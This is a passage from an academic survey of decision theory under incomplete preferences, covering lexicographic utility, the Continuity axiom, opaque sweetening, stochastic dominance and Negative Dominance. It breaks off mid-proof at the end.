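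We can choose a zero and a unit for each entry in the list, and we can add any multiple of an earlier entry to a later one. For example, adding 1,000 times the chance of survival to the expected dollars makes the second entry 1,010 for ten dollars, 1,000 for nothing and 0 for death. This doesn't change the agent's preferences, because the agent compares second entries only when two lotteries have the same chance of survival, and in that case we have added the same amount to both. So the list does not determine a rate at which the agent would trade survival for money.

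With infinitely many outcomes, a finite list may be too short. Hausner and Wendel (1952), in *Ordered vector spaces*, had already allowed lists whose places form any ordered set. Such lists need a restriction, because two different lists might have no first place where they differ. It is enough to require that every non-empty set of a list's nonzero entries has a first member. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017), in *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions*, extend the result from vector spaces to arbitrary convex sets, which include sets of lotteries. They also show that the priorities can have any order. An agent could therefore have no top priority, with every good it cares about outranked by another.

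Instead of a list, we can use a single utility from a number system larger than the reals. Let ε be a positive number smaller than every positive real number, and give death utility 0, getting nothing utility 1, and ten dollars utility 1 + 10ε. A gamble that gives ten dollars with probability p and death otherwise has expected utility p + 10pε, which is below 1 for every real p below 1. *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory* (Pedersen and Alexander, 2025) develops a general theory of this kind, in which utilities are series of powers of ε.

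Their agent ranks gambles that pay different amounts in different states of the world. They call its preferences coherent if no package of swaps it would accept either leaves it no better off in any state while including a swap it strictly prefers, or leaves it worse off by a chosen standard of dominance. They prove that any coherent preferences can be extended to complete ones, and that complete coherent preferences over a linear space of gambles have an expected utility in such a number system. This gives an agent another reason to violate Continuity. A ticket that pays only if a dart lands on one exact point may have zero probability of paying in the ordinary sense, but it can still pay and costs nothing to hold. An agent that prefers the ticket to nothing can give the dart landing on that point an infinitesimal probability.

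### Lists without Completeness

Suppose the agent choosing a career puts survival ahead of both security and creative freedom. It has two rankings, one by survival and then security, the other by survival and then creative freedom. It weakly prefers one option to another exactly when the first is at least as high in both rankings. Law and music are still incomparable if they carry the same risk of death. But if law carries an extra one-in-a-billion chance of death, music is higher in both rankings, so the agent prefers music.

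McCarthy and colleagues prove that a set of lists can represent any reflexive and transitive preferences that satisfy Independence, whether or not they satisfy Completeness or Continuity. The main step is to show that an agent weakly prefers x to y exactly when every complete extension of its preferences that satisfies Transitivity and Independence ranks x at least as high as y. By the result for complete preferences, a list can represent each of these extensions. In 2016, Borie had already proved the theorem for finitely many outcomes.

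The two-score agent also needs lists if it follows the demanding rule, because its preferences then violate mixture continuity. These two represent them:

- the first score, then minus the second score;
- the second score, then minus the first score.

If one option is higher on both scores, both lists rank it higher. The gamble at 0.6 beats music on the first score and ties on the second, so the first list ranks the gamble higher. The second list breaks the tie in favour of music because music has the lower first score. The gamble and music are therefore incomparable, as the rule requires. The negative entries only prevent a preference when one score ties. They don't imply that the agent dislikes security or ranks one score infinitely far above the other.

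In *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, Hara, Ok and Riella (2015) represent preferences without lists and without assuming Completeness, Transitivity or Continuity. If an agent's preferences are reflexive and satisfy Independence, they can be represented by a collection of "coalitions", each of which is a set of ordinary utility functions. The agent weakly prefers x to y exactly when every coalition contains at least one function that gives x at least as high an expected utility as y.

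Two coalitions are enough to represent the survival-first agent's preferences. One contains only the chance of survival. The other contains every function of the form K times the chance of survival plus expected dollars, for K = 1, 2, 3 and so on. If x is safer than y, some K is large enough to make up for any expected dollars lost by choosing x. If they are equally safe, K makes no difference and the ranking depends only on expected dollars.

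### Infinitesimal differences and the edge of a gap

Mixture continuity and the strengthened Archimedean condition together imply Completeness. McCarthy and Mikkola describe both as ways of ruling out infinitesimal differences in value. Lexicographic preferences contain such differences, but it is less clear that the boundary between comparable and incomparable options involves any.

McCarthy and colleagues give a definition that we can use to check. Suppose x ≻ y and s ≻ t. The difference between s and t is infinitesimal relative to the difference between x and y if, for every probability ε above 0,

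εx + (1−ε)t ≻ εy + (1−ε)s.

In other words, an arbitrarily small chance of getting x rather than y outweighs an almost certain chance of getting s rather than t.

For the survival-first agent, let x and t both be receiving nothing, y be death, and s be receiving ten dollars. The left side is then receiving nothing for certain, and the right side is death with probability ε and ten dollars otherwise. The agent prefers the left side for every ε, so ten dollars is infinitesimal relative to survival.

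For the two-score agent, let x and y be the best and worst outcomes, s the gamble at 0.6, and t music. The left side leads by ε on the second score, but its lead on the first is ε − 0.2(1−ε), which is negative when ε is below 1/6. The agent therefore has a gap at these small chances, where the definition requires a strict preference, so the difference between the gamble and music is not infinitesimal. The two differences are not of comparable size either, because a chance of getting the gamble rather than music adds nothing to the second score and so never makes up for a chance of getting the worst outcome rather than the best.

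None of this agent's differences is infinitesimal relative to any other under either rule, because a fixed lead on a score always exceeds a small enough fraction of any other lead on that score.

So both conditions rule out infinitesimal differences, but they also rule out some preferences that involve no such differences. A weaker condition would rule out only the infinitesimals: if every mixture of x and y that gives x some chance is preferred to z, then z is not preferred to y. The survival-first agent violates this condition, while the two-score agent satisfies it on both rules. Someone can therefore reject infinitesimal differences and still have mild gaps. The further requirement that strict preferences never end abruptly at a gap leads to Completeness, and a person who thinks there are gaps has less reason to accept that requirement.

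### Tiny risks of death

The usual defence of Continuity appeals to everyday behaviour, in which people evidently accept small risks of catastrophe for small gains. Levin's example is crossing a street for a ten-dollar bill. Stefánsson, in *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk*, considers the same argument with a dropped five-pound note. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005), in *Value and Unacceptable Risk*, add the example of a driver who doesn't bother to put on a seat belt.

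Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reply that this doesn't settle whether rationality requires Continuity. Defenders of Continuity claim that it does, so they have to show that it is unreasonable to refuse these risks because the gain doesn't seem worth it. The behaviour shows at most that most people don't have preferences that violate Continuity, and it may not even show that, since, as Stefánsson points out, the people taking the risk may never think of the potential catastrophe.

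This reply seems right, but preferences like the survival-first agent's would be very hard to live with. Almost everything a person does affects their chance of survival a little, so money, friendship and everything else ranked below survival would hardly ever affect a choice.

The argument is even weaker against gaps. Someone who crosses the street prefers a gamble with a tiny chance of death to getting nothing. The same person might refuse ten dollars at a one-in-a-thousand risk of death and, for some range of risks in between, have no preference between the gamble and getting nothing. Crossing the street gives no reason to think that the gamble is exactly as good as getting nothing at some particular risk.

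Stefánsson asks whether someone could reject Continuity for catastrophes and accept a weaker version elsewhere. He considers people who want to maximize a continuous quantity, such as lifetime income, when there is no risk. The possible incomes are ranked from worst to best, and each is assumed to be only slightly better than the one below.

1. Assume Continuity for neighbouring incomes only. Then the second-best income is exactly as good as some gamble between the best and the third-best.
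2. Assume that a slightly higher chance of the best income can make up for a slightly worse consolation prize. Then the person is indifferent between that gamble and one between the best and the fourth-best.
3. Repeat this down to the worst income. If indifference is transitive, the second-best income is exactly as good as some gamble between the best and the worst.

With a similar assumption about improving the top prize, full Continuity follows. The argument doesn't use Independence, which Stefánsson rejects on other grounds. It requires anyone who treats destitution as infinitely worse than a modest income to say where in the sequence the trade-offs stop. Stefánsson suggests stopping them at a threshold, possibly a vague one, below which outcomes count as catastrophic. Someone with gaps in their preferences can object earlier, since step 1 already assumes an exact equivalence.

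### Gustafsson's argument for Continuity

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson defends the Archimedean form of Continuity. Suppose a ≻ b ≻ c, but an agent's preferences between b and mixtures of a and c violate this form. Gustafsson uses Completeness to rule out a preferential gap between b and any mixture. No mixture can be exactly as good as b either, because the Archimedean form would then hold, given Transitivity and Independence. The agent must therefore be either a pessimist, who prefers b to every mixture, or an optimist, who prefers every mixture to b.

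The survival-first agent is a pessimist about ten dollars, nothing and death. With these outcomes, the argument goes like this:

1. The agent prefers ten dollars to nothing. Gustafsson assumes that a strict preference always survives some small loss, so suppose the agent also prefers one dollar to nothing.
2. It prefers nothing to any gamble between ten dollars and death. By Transitivity, it therefore prefers one dollar to any such gamble.
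3. If it holds one of these gambles, it will pay nine dollars to replace the gamble with a certain ten dollars, which leaves it with one.
4. It will pay the same nine dollars however close the risk of death is to zero.

Similarly, an optimist, such as a dying patient who puts survival first, would give up a fixed part of her children's inheritance for any chance of a cure, however small.

Unlike the victim of an ordinary money pump, this agent gets something for its nine dollars, the removal of a real risk of death. Gustafsson therefore needs a stronger principle, Limit Unexploitability, which forbids paying a fixed amount when one is arbitrarily likely to get nothing in return. He concedes that this principle may be less plausible than the one behind ordinary money pumps, though he still finds it compelling. That is why he calls the argument only "almost" a money-pump argument.

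An ordinary money pump can't establish Continuity. Gustafsson's counterexample is Stochastic Leximin. This rule compares two lotteries by their chance of the worst outcome, then of the next worst, and so on, and ranks higher whichever has the smaller chance at the first difference. It satisfies Completeness, Transitivity and Independence but violates Continuity, and no money pump can lead an agent that follows it to a sure loss.

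One might object that paying nine dollars is reasonable if survival is infinitely more valuable than money. Gustafsson answers that the agent should then be willing to pay any finite sum for an arbitrarily small reduction in risk, which seems fanatical. But he adds that an infinite difference in value might justify this, so the argument is compelling only if rationality rules out such differences. Someone who puts survival first already thinks no sum of money is worth any risk of death, and the argument gives them little reason to change their mind.

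The argument doesn't work against violations at the edge of a gap. Suppose the two-score agent follows the lenient rule and holds the gamble at 0.6 mixed with a small chance of the worst outcome. The most it would pay to remove that chance shrinks to zero as the chance does, so no one can charge it a fixed price however small the chance is. Gustafsson excludes this kind of violation only by assuming Completeness, for which he has a separate money-pump argument.

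## Stochastic dominance when outcomes are incomparable

A lottery, as defined so far, is just a list of outcomes and their probabilities, so it makes no difference which event leads to which outcome. Suppose one gamble on a fair coin pays $4 on heads and $2 on tails, and another pays $1 on heads and $3 on tails. The second pays more if the coin lands tails. But the first has a half chance of $4 where the second has a half chance of $3, and a half chance of $2 where the second has a half chance of $1, so anyone who likes money should prefer the first. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, use this example to introduce the following principle:

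- Stochastic Dominance: an agent should prefer one gamble to another if, for every outcome of either gamble, the first gives at least as high a chance of something at least as good, and for some outcome it gives a higher chance.

The principle is hard to reject when the outcomes are sums of money. It is more contentious when there are preferential gaps between them.

### Hare's opaque sweetening case

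Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, raised the problem that philosophers now call opaque sweetening. With the two-score agent's careers, it goes like this. Law scores (0.6, 0.4) and music (0.4, 0.6), and their sweetened versions, law⁺ and music⁺, score 0.01 more on both. The agent has no preference between either version of law and either version of music. It must choose between two gambles on a fair coin:

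| Gamble | Heads | Tails | Average scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | law | music | (0.50, 0.50) |
| Sweetened | music⁺ | law⁺ | (0.51, 0.51) |

Both gambles give a half chance of something at least as good as law and a half chance of something at least as good as music. Only the sweetened gamble gives any chance of something at least as good as law⁺ or music⁺. Stochastic Dominance therefore requires the agent to prefer the sweetened gamble.

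But however the coin lands, the agent will not get an outcome it prefers to what the plain gamble would have given it. On heads it gets music⁺ instead of law, and on tails law⁺ instead of music, and there is a gap between the options in each pair. This suggests a rival principle:

- Statewise Maximality: if there is no state of the world in which an agent prefers one gamble's outcome to another's, it may rationally not prefer the first gamble.

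If rationality allows mild gaps, at most one of the two principles is true.

The multi-utility rule, on which the agent prefers a gamble if it has higher expected utility under every utility function in the agent's set, gives the same result as Stochastic Dominance. Under each function, the sweetened gamble's advantage is half the gain from law to law⁺ plus half the gain from music to music⁺, which is positive however the function ranks law against music. The same preference follows without Continuity. By Independence, replacing law with law⁺ improves a fifty-fifty lottery between law and music, and replacing music with music⁺ improves it again, so by Transitivity the agent prefers the lottery with both replacements. A defender of Statewise Maximality who accepts Independence and Transitivity for lotteries therefore has to deny that an agent's preferences between gambles depend only on the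 probabilities of their outcomes.

Hare developed a theory for each side. Under prospectism, an option is permissible if and only if it has the highest expected utility on at least one complete ranking that fills the gaps in the agent's preferences. Under deferentialism, the agent may defer to a better-informed version of itself. Hare cautiously favours prospectism. Ralf Bader's *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) also defends Stochastic Dominance for such cases.

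### The argument from full information

Francis and Gustafsson set out the main argument for Statewise Maximality like this:

1. If there is no state in which the agent prefers the sweetened gamble's outcome, it can be certain that it would not prefer that gamble if it had full information.
2. If it can be certain of this, it may rationally not prefer the sweetened gamble now.
3. So it may rationally not prefer the sweetened gamble.

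The first premise is true as long as learning how the coin landed doesn't change the agent's preferences between careers, and the dispute is about the second premise.

A deferentialist defends deferring to the agent's informed self on the grounds that this self has the same values and knows more. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Hare's 2013 book, *The Limits of Kindness*, gives a rescue case. Suppose that, if you knew who was where, you would have no preference between saving one person in three hours and saving a different person in two and a half. Then you may also have no preference when you don't know, although one rescue is certain to be quicker.

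Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, argues for LINK, the principle that if only value matters and you are certain that neither option will bring about more value than the other, you are not required to choose either. She argues that expected value matters only because it helps us obtain value, so a theory that violates LINK has an "expected-value fetish". She compares such a theory to a doctor who recommends spinach over kale to a patient who cares only about health, when neither would make the patient healthier than the other.

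In Schoenfield's example, a donor has to deliver cash to either a meals programme or an arts programme, whose outcomes are on a par. One office is to the east and the other to the west, but the donor has forgotten which is which. A traveller walking east could use a ride. LINK permits the donor to drive west, while all the utility functions favour driving east. Schoenfield grants that many people feel the donor should drive east, but thinks this feeling can be explained away, because we usually can't rule out that two unknown outcomes are equally good or that one is better, and then a small bonus can be a reason to choose the option that has it.

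Bales and colleagues defend a similar principle, Competitiveness, which says that an action is permissible if in every state its outcome is no worse than that of any alternative. They argue for it by analogy with ordinary dominance reasoning. Doody objects to the analogy in *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*. When two options are each at least as good as the other in every state, the agent is indifferent between their outcomes in every state, so the options are the same in every respect that matters. But when each is merely no worse than the other, their outcomes may be incomparable, so the agent may still have more reason to choose one of them.

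### Deferring to one's informed self

Francis and Gustafsson argue that deference to one's informed self is not reliable in general. Suppose one gamble gives law⁺ on heads and law on tails, and another gives law on heads and law⁺ on tails. The agent knows that its informed self will not be indifferent between them, since one will have given law⁺ and the other law. But before the coin lands, the agent should be indifferent, because both gambles give the same chances of the same outcomes.

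A deferentialist could reply that we should defer only about how two options are related, and not about how they are not related. But the informed self will also prefer one of these gambles to the other. That is a fact about how they are related, and the agent still shouldn't defer to it by having some strict preference now.

Another possibility is to defer only about relations that settle what to choose. Suppose you can bet $2 on heads or on tails and get back $3 if you win, or decline to bet. Your informed self will prefer one of the bets to declining, but you should decline because either bet loses 50 cents on average. Schoenfield accepts a similar verdict in a case from Frank Jackson. A doctor can give a sick child one of three pills. The first cures the child but causes a mild headache. One of the other two cures the child perfectly and the other kills, but the doctor doesn't know which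 is which. The doctor is certain that one of these two would be better than the first pill, but should give the first.

These cases undermine the simplest argument for Statewise Maximality. If the agent may defer about "not preferred" but not about "not indifferent", the deferentialist has to explain why. The cases don't refute Statewise Maximality itself, which concerns only the absence of a preference for one particular gamble.

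### The three-gamble cycle

Another possible defence of the second premise is close to Schoenfield's. The point of choosing well between gambles is to get outcomes one prefers, so preferring the sweetened gamble seems pointless if doing so can't lead to a preferred outcome.

This needs to be made exact. It can't mean that an agent should maximize its chance of getting the preferred outcome, because a 40% chance of a large prize can be worth taking. Francis and Gustafsson consider a better version, which weighs how much the agent prefers one gamble's outcome to the other's in each state and treats a state as neutral if there is no preference. This version does support Statewise Maximality, but it also supports a stricter principle:

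- Strict Statewise Maximality: if one gamble's outcome is never dispreferred to the other's and is preferred in at least one state, the agent must prefer that gamble.

Now take three equally likely states and these three gambles:

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | law⁺ | music | law |
| G₂ | law | law⁺ | music |
| G₃ | music | law | law⁺ |

The agent prefers G₁'s outcome to G₂'s in state 1 and has a preferential gap between their outcomes in the other two states, so the strict principle requires it to prefer G₁ to G₂. Likewise, it must prefer G₂ to G₃ because of state 2, and G₃ to G₁ because of state 3, which makes its preferences cyclic. On the multi-utility rule, the agent is indifferent among all three gambles, since each gives a one-third chance each of law⁺, law and music.

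Francis and Gustafsson therefore reject the strict principle, and with it the idea that a gap makes a state neutral. The cycle is also a problem for a stronger form of Competitiveness that Bales and colleagues suggest, on which an agent must choose a competitive action if some available actions are competitive and others are not. In pairwise choices between these gambles, the agent would have to choose G₁ over G₂, G₂ over G₃ and G₃ over G₁. But their case against prospectism uses only the weaker form, which gives only permissions and so doesn't generate the cycle. In *Parity and Pareto*, Hedden finds a similar problem in ethics. Many authors have stated the Pareto principle with "not worse" where it should have "at least as good". This version makes "better than" cyclic if some outcomes are on a par.

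### Counting considerations instead of states

Francis and Gustafsson propose connecting gambles and outcomes through considerations, which are respects in which one gamble or outcome is preferred to another. Suppose law pays better, music is more fulfilling, and the sweetening is an extra dollar of salary. Fulfilment favours the plain gamble on tails and the sweetened gamble on heads, by equal amounts. Pay favours the plain gamble on heads, but it favours the sweetened gamble on tails by slightly more. Together, these considerations favour the sweetened gamble, although it does not lead to a preferred career on either heads or tails. Francis and Gustafsson think Statewise Maximality puts too much weight on overall rankings because it leaves out the considerations behind them. They reject Negative Dominance, a related principle about gambles and their outcomes, for the same reason.

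Hare had made a similar argument. In his version, a coin toss decides which of two prizes goes in which of two opaque boxes, and the right-hand box also contains a dollar. Hare argues that the dollar is a reason to take the right-hand box, and that every reason to take the left-hand box is equally a reason to take the right-hand one. Schoenfield replies that this depends on how we distinguish one reason from another. "I would help one of the two programmes" is a reason to drive either way, but "I would help whichever programme is in the west" is a reason only to drive west.

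Bales and colleagues reply with a counterexample in which your possessions have burned. A charity has put a voucher for a suit shop in one box and a voucher for a casual clothes shop in the other. It has also added a dollar to the right-hand box, and a suit to each box if the coin landed heads.

| Box | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Right | suit voucher, suit, dollar | casual voucher, dollar |
| Left | casual voucher, suit | suit voucher |

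You strongly prefer the casual voucher with a suit to any outcome that includes the suit voucher, because it would let you be comfortable most days and still impress your bosses. So you should take the left box. But each item in the left box is just as likely to be in the right box, which also has the dollar, so treating each item as a separate reason would favour the right box. Bales and colleagues conclude that reasons apply to whole outcomes rather than to the individual items in them.

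This is a good objection to counting items, but not to Stochastic Dominance. Stochastic Dominance doesn't require taking the right box here, because only the left box gives any chance of the casual voucher with a suit. Francis and Gustafsson can also treat having a mixed wardrobe as a consideration in its own right.

Hare's other argument uses a single opaque box containing one of the two prizes. You can take it with or without an extra dollar, and obviously you should take the dollar. The chances are the same as in the two-box case, so if only chances matter, you should take the dollar there too. Bales and colleagues reply that taking the dollar is obviously right in the one-box case only because it makes you better off in every state. To test this, they replace the coin with a die, so that one prize has a 1/6 chance of being in the box. You should still take the dollar with the single box,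 but in the corresponding two-box case prospectism permits either choice.

We would expect this difference if only chances matter, because with the die the two cases no longer offer the same chances. Still, Bales and colleagues are right that the one-box judgment supports prospectism less than it seems to. In the career case, Stochastic Dominance applies only if the coin is exactly fair. Under the multi-utility rule, which is slightly more permissive, the two-score agent prefers the sweetened gamble when the probability of heads is between 0.475 and 0.525, but has a preferential gap at 1/6.

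### The coin-flip indifference argument

Francis and Gustafsson also use Transitivity and the Sure-Thing Principle to argue directly against Statewise Maximality. Under the Sure-Thing Principle, if two gambles have the same outcome in some states, the agent's preference between them is the same as its preference conditional on those states not occurring. This principle is the counterpart of Independence for gambles on states.

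Call an agent coin-flip indifferent between two outcomes if it doesn't care which of two equally likely states leads to which outcome. The first step is to show that this relation is transitive. Suppose the agent is coin-flip indifferent between law and the worst outcome, and between the worst outcome and music. Then consider these gambles on three equally likely states:

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
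|---|---|---|---|
| H₁ | law | music | worst |
| H₂ | worst | music | law |
| H₃ | music | worst | law |
| H₄ | music | law | worst |

H₁ and H₂ agree in state 2 and otherwise swap law and the worst outcome, so the agent is indifferent between them. H₂ and H₃ swap the worst outcome and music, and H₃ and H₄ swap law and the worst outcome again. By Transitivity, the agent is indifferent between H₁ and H₄. These have the same outcome in state 3, so by the Sure-Thing Principle the agent is also indifferent between them if state 3 doesn't occur. It is therefore coin-flip indifferent between law and music. (Heads and tails can serve as states 1 and 2, provided that some third state is possible.)

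The rest of the argument takes three steps:

1. The agent is indifferent between the plain gamble and a flipped version with music on heads and law on tails.
2. It prefers the sweetened gamble to the flipped version, since music⁺ is better than music and law⁺ is better than law.
3. By Transitivity, it prefers the sweetened gamble to the plain one.

The argument assumes that an agent is coin-flip indifferent between two outcomes whenever one is at least as good as the other in every dimension the agent cares about. This is why the argument uses the worst outcome, which scores below both careers in both dimensions, as an intermediate step. One might object that the assumption is too close to Stochastic Dominance. Francis and Gustafsson answer that the case against Stochastic Dominance comes from incomparable outcomes, while the assumption concerns only comparable ones. Someone who rejects the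 assumption would have to give up almost all reasoning from probabilities alone.

A second objection is that if law's advantage over the worst outcome counts equally on heads and tails, and so does music's, we could compare the two advantages and rank the careers. This doesn't follow, because law's advantage is (0.6, 0.4) and music's is (0.4, 0.6), and these are as incomparable as the careers themselves.

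### Doody's two buttons

In *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, Doody (2019) argues that any plausible decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences will violate Transitivity if it includes the Never Worse Principle. On this principle, you shouldn't disprefer an option that never does worse than the alternative. In *Hard Choices Made Harder*, Doody gives the argument with a weaker principle, on which you are merely not required to disprefer such an option. This weaker principle is in effect Statewise Maximality.

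Two buttons determine whether you win a ski trip and whether you win a beach holiday. You can't rank the two prizes, and you value each independently of the other. A fair coin has been tossed, but you can't see how it landed. Pressing the first button wins you the ski trip if the coin landed heads, and not pressing it wins you the ski trip if the coin landed tails. Pressing the second button wins you the beach holiday if the coin landed tails, and not pressing it wins you the beach holiday if the coin landed heads.

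| Choice | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Push neither | beach | ski |
| Push only "ski" | ski and beach | nothing |
| Push both | ski | beach |

Pushing only "ski" instead of neither adds a ski trip on heads and removes one on tails. The gain and the loss are equally large and equally likely, so you should be indifferent. Pushing "beach" as well removes a beach holiday on heads and adds one on tails, so you should be indifferent about that too. If indifference is transitive, you should then be indifferent between pushing neither and pushing both. If pushing both also came with $20, you should prefer it to pushing neither. But whether the coin lands heads or tails, the outcome of pushing neither is not worse than the outcome of pushing both with the $20, because an extra $20 isn't enough to make you prefer one trip to the other.

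Doody's argument uses a principle Doody calls Orthogonal Equipoise, rather than the Sure-Thing Principle used in the argument from coin-flip indifference. Under Orthogonal Equipoise, you should be indifferent between two options if there is no gap between their outcomes in any state and the possible gains and losses balance on average. Defenders of Never Worse often object to comparing an outcome in one state with an outcome in another. Orthogonal Equipoise avoids this by comparing outcomes within each state and then weighing the differences.

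The two arguments have the same structure. Each step from H₁ to H₄, like each button, involves a swap with no gap in any state. Gaps appear only between the two ends. This is why Doody thinks defenders of Never Worse should give up Transitivity. An agent that holds the option of pushing both buttons with $20 could swap it for pushing neither, across a gap, and then accept two swaps it is indifferent to. It would end up pushing both without the $20. Agents with incomplete preferences already face money pumps, but Doody considers the money pump against agents who violate Transitivity more serious.

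### The price of each position

Doody also argues for the other side. Suppose you can either pay $2.50 for the sweetened option or roll a die. If the die lands on 1, you get the unsweetened option, and otherwise you get the sweetened one for free.

| Choice | Heads, die 1 | Heads, die 2–6 | Tails, die 1 | Tails, die 2–6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the fee | ski + $17.50 | ski + $17.50 | beach + $17.50 | beach + $17.50 |
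| Let the die decide | beach | ski + $20 | ski | beach + $20 |

Letting the die decide is never worse than paying and has a 5/6 chance of being better, so it seems strange that rationality could forbid it. But prospectism requires you to pay if you value money linearly, because the die is worth only $16.67 on average and the two trips are equally likely either way. Doody derives the same requirement from Orthogonal Equipoise, dominance and Transitivity. Anyone who accepts those principles must therefore accept that an option can be impermissible even when it is never worse and probably better. Stochastic Dominance alone doesn't require paying, because only the die gives any chance of a trip with $20.

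Defenders of Stochastic Dominance must reject the second premise of the argument from full information, and with it LINK and Competitiveness. Those who also accept the multi-utility rule have to explain the die case. The best available explanation seems to be the one that appeals to considerations, on which the chances of the two trips are the same and money is a consideration in favour of paying the fee.

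Defenders of Statewise Maximality must deny that the agent has to be coin-flip indifferent between law and music. They then have to reject Transitivity, the Sure-Thing Principle, or coin-flip indifference between comparable outcomes. Rejecting the Sure-Thing Principle doesn't answer Doody's argument, so there they must reject either Transitivity or Orthogonal Equipoise. Rejecting Transitivity entirely would be awkward for anyone whose reason for believing in gaps is the small improvement argument, which relies on PI-transitivity. But that argument compares outcomes such as careers, so one could keep Transitivity for outcomes and reject it only for gambles. That means rejecting PI-transitivity for gambles, not just the transitivity of indifference. In Doody's case, you prefer pushing both buttons with the $20 to pushing both without it. You are indifferent between pushing both and pushing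 only "ski", and between pushing only "ski" and pushing neither. Applying PI-transitivity twice then implies that you prefer pushing both with the $20 to pushing neither.

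## Negative Dominance against Independence

The two-score agent prefers a fair coin toss between law and music, at (0.5, 0.5), to teaching, at (0.45, 0.45), even though it prefers neither career to teaching. Lederman (2024), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, proposes a principle that rules this out:

- Negative Dominance: an agent should prefer one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second.

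Negative Dominance is trivial for complete preferences. If the agent prefers no outcome of the first lottery to any outcome of the second, then every outcome of the second is at least as good as every outcome of the first, and no sensible theory would rank the first lottery above the second. The principle is a substantive constraint when preferences are incomplete, and Lederman proves that it then conflicts with Independence.

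### The case for the principle

Lederman's first argument is about explanation. If an agent has no interest in chance as such, something about the prizes should explain why it prefers a lottery. If it prefers none of the prizes to what it would otherwise get, the preference seems to have no basis. (Some people enjoy gambling, or like a coin toss because it spares them a decision. The principle isn't meant for them.)

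His second argument compares two choices. Suppose an agent who is offered law, music and teaching may choose any of them. The agent is then offered a choice between teaching and a coin toss between law and music instead. It would be odd if the agent now had to take the toss.

Someone could reply that teaching is impermissible in the three-way choice. Hare's prospectism and a rule of Isaac Levi's both imply this, because no weighted average of the two scores ranks teaching first. But they also permit teaching when the only alternative is law, and when the only alternative is music. Lederman finds it implausible that teaching becomes impermissible when law and music are both available.

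Negative Dominance is weaker than Statewise Maximality, which compares outcomes only within each state. In opaque sweetening cases, the agent prefers law⁺ to law, although the two come up on different sides of the coin. Negative Dominance therefore allows the agent to prefer the sweetened gamble, as Stochastic Dominance requires. Stochastic Dominance doesn't settle the choice between the toss and teaching, because only teaching can yield something at least as good as teaching, and only the toss can yield something at least as good as law.

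### Manzini and Mariotti's sure-thing principles

Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti had already proposed a stronger principle. Manzini and Mariotti (2004), in *How vague can one be?*, consider an agent that can keep its options open between a and b instead of choosing at once, which they write a ⊕ b. Unlike a lottery, a ⊕ b involves no probabilities. They take strict preference as basic and count the agent as undecided whenever it prefers neither option, so they don't separate gaps from indifference. They state two versions of a sure-thing principle:

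- Preference version: if a ≻ b and c ≻ d, then a ⊕ c ≻ b ⊕ d.
- Vagueness version: if the agent is undecided between a and b, and between c and d, then it is undecided between a ⊕ c and b ⊕ d.

They regard the first as uncontroversial and the second as less compelling. The preference version rules out cycles of strict preference. With countably many options, this is enough to guarantee a utility function u and a vagueness function σ such that

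a ≻ b if and only if u(a) > u(b) + σ(a, b).

The agent prefers a only if its advantage in utility exceeds the vagueness of the comparison. This representation restricts preferences very little, because σ can differ for every pair. It fits the career example if u is the average score and σ is large enough for each pair with a gap.

Adding two axioms gives a more informative result. Under the first, the agent is undecided between two options exactly when it would rather keep both open than settle on either. Under the second, adding an option worse than one already available makes no difference. Together with the preference version, these axioms imply the vagueness version, and σ(a, b) depends only on b, so it can be written σ(b). Each option b then has an interval from u(b) to u(b) + σ(b), and the agent prefers a to b exactly when the bottom of a's interval is above the top of b's.

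Even without lotteries, intervals can't represent the two-score agent. Since it prefers law⁺ to law and music⁺ to music, each unsweetened career's interval must lie below its sweetened version's interval. Whichever sweetened interval has the higher bottom must then lie above both unsweetened intervals. So the agent would have to prefer law⁺ to music or music⁺ to law, but it has a gap within each of these pairs.

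The same problem arises for lotteries. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, also by Lederman, states Manzini and Mariotti's 2008 axiom that if f₁ ∥ g₁ and f₂ ∥ g₂, then αf₁ + (1−α)f₂ ∥ αg₁ + (1−α)g₂. Law and music are each incomparable with teaching, so the axiom implies that a coin toss between law and music is also incomparable with teaching, which agrees with Negative Dominance. But law⁺ ∥ music and music⁺ ∥ law, so the axiom also implies that a toss between the two sweetened careers is incomparable with a toss between the two plain ones, whereas Stochastic Dominance requires a preference for the sweetened toss. Manzini and Mariotti noticed this conflict two years before Hare published his version.

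Their axiom applies whenever the outcomes can be paired so that there is a gap within each pair. Negative Dominance avoids the conflict because it applies only if the agent prefers no outcome of one lottery to any outcome of the other.

### Apples and oranges

Lederman's first impossibility result concerns a consumer who gains or loses apples and oranges. The pair (x, y) stands for a gain of x apples and y oranges, so (0, 0) is what the consumer has now. These four premises are inconsistent:

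- Pareto: (x, y) ≽ (x′, y′) if x ≥ x′ and y ≥ y′.
- Converse Pareto: (x, y) ≽ (x′, y′) only if x ≥ x′ and y ≥ y′.
- Expectationalism: the consumer is indifferent between any lottery and a certain gain of its average number of apples and oranges.
- Negative Dominance.

Pareto and Converse Pareto together amount to the lenient rule, with fruit in place of scores. The proof uses a coin toss between (4, −2) and (−2, 4). The toss yields an average of one apple and one orange, so by Expectationalism it is exactly as good as (1, 1). The consumer prefers (1, 1) to (0, 0), and therefore prefers the toss to (0, 0). But by Converse Pareto, the consumer prefers neither (4, −2) nor (−2, 4) to (0, 0), so preferring the toss violates Negative Dominance.

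Lederman blames Expectationalism. A toss between (4, 4) and (−2, −2) has the same average as the first toss, (1, 1), because averages don't reflect whether gaining one fruit means losing the other. A consumer might reasonably prefer this second toss to their current holdings without preferring the first.

### The proof against Independence

The main result keeps Pareto, Converse Pareto and Negative Dominance, but replaces Expectationalism with two premises that are harder to reject:

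- Unidimensional Expectations: if a lottery's outcomes differ only in apples, or only in oranges, the consumer is indifferent between the lottery and its average.
- Independence, in the same "if and only if" form as in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.

Unidimensional Expectations is close to a definition of valuing each fruit linearly while being neutral about risk. It does not apply to the toss between (4, −2) and (−2, 4), whose outcomes differ in both fruits. The proof, with the numbers from the first result, is this:

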